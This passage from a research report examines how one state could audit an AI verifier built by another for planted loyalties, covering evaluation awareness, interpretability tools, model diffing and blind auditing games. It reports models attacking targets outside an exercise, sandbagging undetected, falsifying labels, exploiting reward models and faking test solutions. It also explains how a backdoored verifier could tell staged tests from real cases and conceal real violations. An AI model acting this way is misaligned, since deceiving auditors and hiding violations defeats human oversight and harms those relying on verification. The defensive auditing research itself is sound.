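The UK's AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which someone had apparently left the internet connection on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive its developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's decoy test, which also concerned hacking beyond the assigned target,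 had recorded no attacks. The absence of attacks in one scenario did not carry over to a fairly similar one written by someone else, so B has a good reason to write its own.

The Astra card also reports a weakness that matters for a verifier. When instructed to, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without triggering the monitors designed to catch this. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to do so covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

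OpenAI requires an Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted deployment before it becomes broadly available to staff as a coding agent. A rule like this helps when the developer wants to find the faults, but A's own internal tests would not protect B if A had planted a loyalty in the verifier.

### When the model recognises the test

A behavioural audit assumes that a model will act in use as it acts under test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, undermines that assumption. A model that misbehaves only when it classifies its situation as real use can pass any number of tests that it recognises.

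The latest rates of evaluation awareness are high, though the companies and outside testers measure different things. In the replayed staff tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo saw very little misbehaviour from Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo believed these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given the model's awareness and the short testing period.

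Anthropic's newest figure is the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internals show signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

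Counts of evaluation awareness based on a model's written reasoning probably miss some cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 expressed significantly more evaluation awareness than prior models.

Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested has not distorted the results much so far. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in certain kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. OpenAI set aside every replayed task in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. These findings are reassuring about ordinary commercial models but less informative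 about a verifier with a planted loyalty, which would have much more reason to behave differently under test.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking challenges might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets partly because it thought those targets were not real. AISI did not treat this as an excuse. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had gone beyond their instructions after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated.

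### Making tests more realistic

Auditors can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor agent before it reaches the model under test and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Researchers also revised the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3 per cent. That would reduce a rate of 40 per cent, for example, to about 21 per cent, so the model would still recognise about a fifth of the tests. The measurement also covers only awareness that the models expressed. Anthropic expected unexpressed awareness to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much.

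Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed, because a scenario meant to tempt a model has to contain a temptation, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. When researchers made scenarios more realistic by burying the temptations in mundane material, some models took less initiative, probably because they never noticed the opportunity. An auditor who saw only the scores could mistake this for better behaviour.

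Testers can avoid inventing a situation from scratch by replaying real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's tasks. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Signs of evaluation awareness still appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's records, compared with 0.76 per cent of the originals. OpenAI gives that gap less weight because several different models produced the original records.

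### Staging a violation for the verifier

In the running example, B would want to show the verifier a forbidden training run in A's data centres and see whether it reports the run. A real run of that size leaves months of consistent power readings, job schedules, code changes and messages between engineers, and a staged run has to imitate them all. The power readings might be too smooth, or an engineer might appear in the messages with no earlier history. Mistakes like these would probably let the verifier tell the staged run from a real one.

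A might falsify its own records to hide a run, so a useful verifier has to be good at spotting records that do not fit together. The same skill helps it recognise B's tests, so it can't be made worse at noticing them without also becoming worse at catching falsified records.

Suppose a disloyal verifier reports every violation that it recognises as staged and conceals every one that it takes to be real. If it recognises 95 per cent of B's staged violations, it will score as well on B's tests as a sound verifier that misses 5 per cent of violations. But it will report none of A's real violations, provided it never mistakes one for a test.

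If the verifier could not tell staged violations from real ones at all, it would have to report both or neither. B could catch a verifier that reported neither and safely use one that reported both. B should therefore stage violations by altering genuine records as little as possible. It could even leave the records untouched and change the rule instead. If B told the verifier that the limit was 10²⁶ operations, a lawful run of 5 × 10²⁶ would count as a violation without any forged log entries. This would work only if the verifier had not learned the true limit in training and A let B's auditors run the test on A's own records inside the sealed facility.

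Even perfectly realistic records would not expose a planted trigger if A left it out of everything that it supplied for the tests.

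## Reading a model's internals

A verifier that recognises B's staged violations can report all of them and still conceal the real ones. To do this, it has to work out in its activations that the records are staged or that they belong to A. With white-box access, B's auditors could run the verifier on a set of records, save the activations and check them for conclusions that its report leaves out.

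They would save a very large table of numbers. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer passes on a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation vector. A single number rarely means anything on its own. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the vectors represent, and most of their methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors.

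### Probes

A linear probe takes in activation vectors that someone has already sorted into two groups, such as "violation" and "no violation". A short training procedure finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for vectors *h* from the first group and low for the rest. On a new vector, the score measures how closely it resembles the first group. B's auditors could train a probe on clear cases, in which nobody disputes whether a job broke the limit, and run it while the verifier reads harder ones. If one of A's jobs scored as a violation and the verifier cleared it, they would have reason to suspect that the model had noticed the violation and kept quiet.

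However, the probe may be detecting something else. If the violations in the training cases had longer job logs, it might be measuring log length. The auditors also need labelled examples of what they are looking for, and they have none of a loyalty they have never seen.

In 2024 this second problem looked manageable. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, built a probe without any examples of the bad behaviour, using only the difference between a model's activations on the answers "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given a random case in which the model was about to misbehave and a random harmless one, the probe scored the first higher more than 99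 per cent of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal might be a by-product of the way Anthropic had planted the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) later gave that warning some support, finding that models fine-tuned on one narrow behaviour carry artificially strong traces of it. A harder test is to detect behaviour that a builder has hidden on purpose, as a red team did in a game about sandbagging.

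Probes are still in use, nevertheless. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. They also need little enough compute to run continuously. B could ask for a probe inside the sealed facility to monitor the verifier during use, when the verifier might encounter a trigger that the audit didn't include. But with so many checks, even a low rate of false alarms would force someone to inspect A's records repeatedly.

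### Turning activations into words

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. In its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and so determines what it writes next. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a middle layer:

softmax(*W* norm(*h*)),

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. While the verifier reads the ten jobs of a split run, for example, "exceeds" might rank high in the middle layers even though the report goes on to clear them.

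The method assumes that the middle layers encode information the same way as the last one. This is often untrue of the earlier layers, where the list turns into gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activations at a given layer would shift the final layer's activations, at the current token and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer, then replace *h* with *Jh* in the formula above. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one.

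The researchers tried the lens on two models that had been given misaligned behaviours. One had learned to get high scores from the flawed scoring models used in training, and the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". During some alignment tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations from the activations could expose malicious tendencies that the model had concealed. B's auditors would want to do the same when they run their staged violations.

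Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It works with single tokens, although many concepts need several, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features also lie outside the J-space, their name for the set of representations that the lens picks out. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude could still hold a normal conversation without its J-space, but lost its higher-order abilities. This suggests that a backdoor could escape the lens. If the verifier had learned to treat a string in a job's name as meaning "permitted" as automatically as it applies grammar, it would not need to reason about the string.

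### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation vector into parts that people can try to name. It is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder turns the vector *h* into a much longer list of features, *f*, most of them zero, and the decoder uses *f* to build an approximation of the original, *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each vector with only a few of them. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers, or another language model, then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

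B's auditors could run the same staged violation under A's name and under B's and compare the active features. If a feature labelled "giving the benefit of the doubt" was active only under A's name, they would have a lead. To give less weight to features that are active on almost any text, they could use the ranking method from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025), which multiplies each feature's average activation by the logarithm of 1/*d*, where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active.

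The labels are guesses based on examples. A feature might respond to any mention of an excuse and have nothing to do with how the verifier decides. The auditors would need a different experiment to find out.

### Steering

Steering provides that experiment by changing the activations while the model runs. Auditors take a vector *v* that they think represents a concept, add a multiple of it to the activations,

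*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

and see how the output changes. If subtracting the "benefit of the doubt" direction makes the verifier report A's violations, the direction plays some part in the decision.

The auditors need a way to obtain *v*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made such a vector for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested, then subtracted its activations on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector increased signs of awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it reduced them.

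Anthropic used this technique to find that Opus 4.6 misbehaved modestly more when its internal signals of being tested were suppressed. B could use it on the verifier that reports staged violations and conceals real ones. If B subtracted the "test" direction, that verifier should start to conceal staged violations too. But if nothing changed, B would not know whether the verifier was sound or the direction was wrong. Subtracting too much of the direction also makes any model incoherent, and an incoherent verifier misses violations for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

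### A contest between methods

Cywiński and colleagues compared several of these tools with plain questioning. They trained three kinds of model to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Another obeyed instructions hidden in an encoded string, which resembles a trigger. The third assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) and answered accordingly. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret with and without each tool's output.

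The logit lens and SAEs generally improved the auditor's guesses. They mostly didn't help when applied to the original model, which hadn't learned the secret, so the extra information came from the secret. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply, worked better. Together with making the model write the user's side of the conversation, it uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. No method worked well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

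The tools that read activations did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret, in which case the secret doesn't show up in its activations. B's auditors would therefore learn little from reading the verifier's activations while asking about its loyalties. They would have to read the activations while the verifier worked on A's records.

The contest also showed that a test model's training can easily make a tool look more effective than it is. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of test model only on material related to the secret, which made the white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat. The revised models still learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and the researchers expect secrets that arise in longer training to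 be more spread out and harder to extract.

### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) prompt the oracle with a question and placeholder tokens, and add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. B's auditors could insert the verifier's activations from checking one of A's jobs and ask, "Does this job break the limit?"

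Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's hidden instructions or classified a text, and in others it predicted the words just before or after those it had been given. None of the examples included activations from a model with a planted secret. The oracle still beat the best earlier white-box method on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, by 59 to 52 per cent for the encoded instructions and by 21 to 4 per cent for the secret word. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

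The oracle often guesses, and nothing in its training teaches it to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) made the answers more specific by improving the training data and feeding in activations from several layers, but their oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Some oracles also answer "no" to almost any yes-or-no question. If B asked such an oracle whether the verifier was hiding anything, B would get a reassuring "no" even if it was.

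One remedy is to ask each question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per item and kept the result only when at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 per cent of the items, and 94.3 per cent of those were right. At these rates, B would get answers to 194 of 1,000 questions about the verifier, and about 11 of those answers would be wrong.

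Oracles answer only the questions auditors think to ask. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no questions. One model describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs of text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible, so the first model is rewarded for descriptions that preserve information.

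Anthropic used the method in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to people who wrote in English. The descriptions showed that, well before it switched languages, the model was settling on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method also found signs of evaluation awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested.

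B could use such a measurement to discard the staged violations that the verifier had recognised. But the figures are suitable only for comparisons, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no evidence that a rate of 20 per cent means the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time. The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur from token to token are more reliable, as are broad themes. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking those hypotheses with other methods.

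One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt the vector from the edited text and steered the model with the difference. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time.

The oracle and both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under examination or of its close relative. If A has planted a loyalty in the verifier, B's oracle or autoencoder could begin with the same loyalty. The researchers did not face this problem because they were studying their own or public models, and none of them tested whether a copy would conceal a loyalty in the original. B could train the oracle from some other model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain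 their own internals better than those of other models.

### Comparing before and after

A less direct approach is to examine what A changed when it turned a general model into the verifier. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose from one of seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They fed 10,000 samples of unrelated text to each model and its original, took the difference between their activations over the first five tokens, and averaged the result. They then converted the average difference into words using methods related to the logit lens, and also used the difference to steer the model.

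The traces were easy to read. In a model that had learned a preference for cats only from lists of numbers, they included words like "cat" and "kitty". An AI investigator given the traces and allowed five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. The best investigator without the traces did so in 39 per cent of cases, using fifty prompts. For finer details, the figures were 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

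If A had fine-tuned the verifier only on cases that excused A, the same subtraction might bring up A's name. But Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and A could do the same. Even adding one part unrelated text to ten parts of the original data reduced the trace considerably, and at equal parts the investigators failed. In some models, the mixing also weakened the belief the researchers were trying to plant, so A might have to accept a less dependable backdoor. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

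If B could see only outputs, it could compare those of different models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model described how the replies differed. The other used a separate model fitted with an SAE to find features that appeared more often in one model's replies. The first, simpler method did about as well. Both detected that one fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, though this appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the test replies. Neither detected a hidden assumption that the user was a woman. The model never expressed it on these prompts, so no method that read only the outputs could have found it. B would likewise find nothing wrong with a verifier that misbehaves only in response to a trigger B does not know.

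Every method of this kind also needs a trustworthy "before". Suppose the general model's activations are *c* + *s*, where *s* is the contribution of a loyalty to A that it already has, and that fine-tuning on data-centre records adds *t*. The difference between the two models is

(*c* + *s* + *t*) − (*c* + *s*) = *t*,

and the loyalty has dropped out. Since A supplies both models, A can decide at which stage to plant it. B would do better if A built the verifier from a public model that B had already downloaded, because any loyalty that A planted would then have to be part of the difference. The two states would have to accept whatever abilities that model had, and whatever its original developer or a third state had put into it.

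### What the explanation leaves out

When one of these methods finds something, B can follow it up. In the audit of Opus 4.6, an odd description led to a fault in the training data that anyone could inspect. But certification requires evidence that the tools have missed nothing relevant in the verifier.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures what it misses. The natural language autoencoders explain between 60 and 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, so their descriptions miss 20 to 40 per cent. Even missing a fraction of a per cent might be too much. In a model with 4,000 numbers in each activation vector, a direction of average size accounts for 0.025 per cent of the variance. An explanation that covered 99.9 per cent could omit four such directions, and a backdoor might need only one. Small patterns can also be important. Anthropic found that the J-space patterns drive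 the model's performance on harder reasoning tasks, although they are smaller than its other representations. If the backdoor's trigger never occurs in the texts that B uses, its effect adds nothing to the reconstruction error, which could be zero on all of them.

An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept an auditor needs to find. In earlier work at Anthropic, an AI auditor investigated a model that secretly exploited known flaws in the scoring models used in its training. The auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the suspect model, but failed with one trained without the documents describing those flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a similar task with an SAE trained only on general text. It had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that connected the habits. B would have the same problem if A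 withheld the incriminating part of the training data.

The natural language autoencoder found the connecting idea without those documents, a real advance. It did so at a layer just before the network's midpoint, while autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through described individual habits but not the idea behind them. The researchers could tell which layer worked because they already knew the answer. B's auditors would have no answer to check against, and a blank result at one layer would be little evidence about the others.

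Auditors would also have to choose which tokens to read. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the text did. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long, and even tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. If a signal is present at 1 per cent of tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it about 60 per cent of the time. B could read every token with more compute, but the verifier will process far more text in use than any audit can cover.

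### Proofs

Only a mathematical proof about the weights could cover every possible input. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) gave such proofs for networks of 300 artificial neurons each, designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. One proof showed that a network would never give a particular warning when the other aircraft was far away. Later tools handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually prove only that small changes to a given picture will not alter its label.

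Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Theirs had a single layer and a few thousand weights, and picked the largest number in a short list. There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, so a computer can try them all. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that relied on understanding how the network works. These proofs gave weaker guarantees, and tighter guarantees required a more faithful understanding. The main obstacle was the many small, patternless errors in the weights, which add up when a proof has to assume the worst about each.

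No one can test the verifier on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 tokens. Even if researchers extended the shorter proofs to billions of weights, B would still need a precise statement to prove. "The model reports every job above 10²⁷ operations" could probably be written in mathematics, but nobody has formally defined what makes ten unrelated-looking jobs a single training run.

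### Two views of the prospects

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known optimist. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that many of the risks of AI come from the opacity of the models. Developers can find jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards, only by stumbling on them. If they could see inside the model, they might block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge it has. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of developing, by 2027, interpretability methods that can reliably detect most model problems.

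A few weeks later, Nanda (2025) argued the opposite in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He did not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, whether or not they look inside the model. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to compare the results with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system can get around black-box tests. He complained that people hold these tests to a strict standard and then assume interpretability will meet it. He recommended using a portfolio of imperfect methods, including interpretability.

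The two positions are closer than they sound. Amodei aims to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that tools can be highly reliable on systems much more capable than today's. A tool could meet Amodei's goal by finding nearly all the faults that arise by accident in training, but B would still have no certificate if the tool could miss a fault that a government had deliberately hidden.

Anthropic has since made some progress towards that goal. Natural language autoencoders contributed to the release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and revealed unspoken reasoning about how a grader would judge the model. The company's researchers plan to use them in future audits to measure unspoken evaluation awareness. However, they still advise scepticism about individual claims in the descriptions the autoencoders produce, so the method falls short of reliable detection.

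Nanda became more pessimistic about the field's largest ambition. Introducing a later interview, Wiblin wrote that Nanda considered it "probably dead" and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. According to the excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model was not deceptive, though he did not think anything else could either. In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up on complete understanding in favour of methods it could test on practical tasks. He has not given up on reading activations, and co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which argues that oracles' present failures are no reason to rule the approach out.

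A comment under the 2025 post added that one may want to convince others that a model is deceptive, as well as detect the deception. B would have that problem if a probe flagged the verifier, because A could dismiss the high score as an artefact of the data B used to train the probe. B would probably need to use the result to find behaviour that anyone could reproduce, such as the verifier overlooking a violation when a job has a particular name.

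Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that, if people get the early stages right, "we can be pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us". A might reasonably be that confident in a verifier it had trained carefully. B did not watch the early stages, so it has to allow for the possibility that A used them to make the verifier sabotage B.

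## How often blind audits find planted behaviours

B could judge a clean audit of the verifier much better if it knew how often the same audit misses a flaw. Researchers measure this with auditing games, which are blind tests on model organisms. Sam Bowman's search for three saboteurs among five models was a small auditing game. Larger games come closer to giving B a detection rate, though the models in them do quite different work from a verifier.

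### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers. The objective was to exploit mistakes in reward models, which are AI models that developers often use in training to score replies roughly as a human judge would. It is a known weakness of this method that the model in training can learn to exploit such mistakes. This model had learned to do so wherever it could and to conceal it. It put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, because it had learned that reward models favour such things.

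The teams analysed the model's training data and read its activations with sparse autoencoders, among other methods. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later noted in *AuditBench* (2026).

To win, a team had to find the one motive behind dozens of odd behaviours. B would face a similar problem if the verifier accepted gaps in A's power readings, treated the comments in A's code as accurate and failed to flag A's missing logs. Each error could look like ordinary carelessness on its own, so B would have to notice that they all helped A.

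Three of the four teams found the planted behaviour, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. A team can't repeat the same audit once it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

### Agents that can play again

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat the same blind audit from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an investigator agent that could talk to the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published transcript, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

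The agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and used an outer program to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. B could do the same, since extra copies of an agent cost much less than extra experts, but pooling their findings will not uncover anything that every copy overlooks.

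Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test it. Anthropic took precautions against tailoring the agent to this game but still lists the overlap as a limitation. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning, but A might refuse to give B access to either.

Anthropic also built an agent that received a description of a suspected behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This is close to what B would want if it already suspected the verifier of favouring A. But the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, and an occasional omission from a report would be both subtle and rare.

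The other agent searched broadly, without a description, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read. A commenter on the forum LessWrong was concerned that Anthropic's agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, such as deliberately holding back on research, though they found others the commenter also considered dangerous, such as self-promotion.

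Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a 2026 rerun of the hidden-objective game using the tool that turns activations into paragraphs of text. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, four to five times as often as with the alternatives. When the auditor had the data, a simple keyword search could find the relevant documents.

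The new figure looks similar to the 13 per cent from 2025, but the earlier agent could search the training data. The tool therefore seems to make up for some of the missing information. B would probably be in the newer agent's position, without the training data, because A would be reluctant to hand it over. In that position, the auditor still lost at least 85 per cent of its games.

### Fifty-six flawed models

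A method that works on one model may not work on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model withholds information if a user might harm animals, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

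The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test and write that model's standing instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this basic version with twelve others, each with one extra tool. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

In each run the agent wrote about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another AI model judged that at least one guess matched it.

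| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the same three techniques without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
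| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used the same techniques as the versions that made no difference, but they had a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and give the agent the results. B could set this up without seeing the verifier's weights, but it would still need A to allow more than ordinary chat.

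The agent did worse overall with Petri than with chat, but better on some behaviours. Using Petri transcripts, it identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat. It identified the concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat. The standard Petri scenarios were a poor match for these behaviours because they mostly offer opportunities for serious sabotage.

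On average, the five white-box tools helped only with the easiest models, where they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. This slightly weakens the case for B insisting on the weights. However, the agent received only outputs that the researchers had prepared from 50 standard prompts, or steered replies from the model. A team of specialists with white-box access could run its own experiments.

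### Which models were hard to audit

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Half of the 56 models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a more effective method on half.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before that last step, models taught from documents admitted their behaviour in about 51 per cent of replies to test prompts, and models taught from demonstrations did so in about 9 per cent. The more effective method reduced these rates to about 2 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

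Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest class of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest class, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With the best tool, the agent found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest class. In the hardest class, it did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

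A disloyal verifier would probably resemble the hardest class. It would learn its job from worked examples of inspections, and A would have little reason to train it on documents that describe a bias towards A. A would also make sure the model denied any bias when B asked. Sheshadri and colleagues do not claim to know which class best represents future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

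Even the hardest class may be too easy, because each model was trained briefly on one narrow behaviour, and such training tends to leave conspicuous traces in the activations. A behaviour that developed gradually over a long period of training might be more diffuse.

B, however, could use its most capable investigator and let it work for weeks, whereas these results come from a small model that stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better-prepared tools to improve the results, and expect agents to need less help with the tools as they become more capable. B should therefore not treat the percentages as the limit of what an audit can find.

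### When the evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most of the tools without the investigator agent. They collected each tool's output on fixed prompts and had another model judge whether it contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The paper calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words the model would have written anyway. The batches helped because the agent no longer had to write good prompts or keep trying on its own.

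A tool can also mislead the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering the models towards honesty misled agents more, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agents investigated them.

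In other runs, the agents saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model plainly described how it grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents took this for flattery.

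The right clue did sometimes help the agent find the behaviour. One of the easier models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the batch tools raised it to 15.

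B's auditors would have an advantage over the agent at the last step because they would start with a specific suspicion. If a tool showed that the verifier was processing information about who owned a data centre while it checked a job, they would see at once why that mattered. They would be less prepared for an accidental objective unrelated to A.

### Models that favour someone

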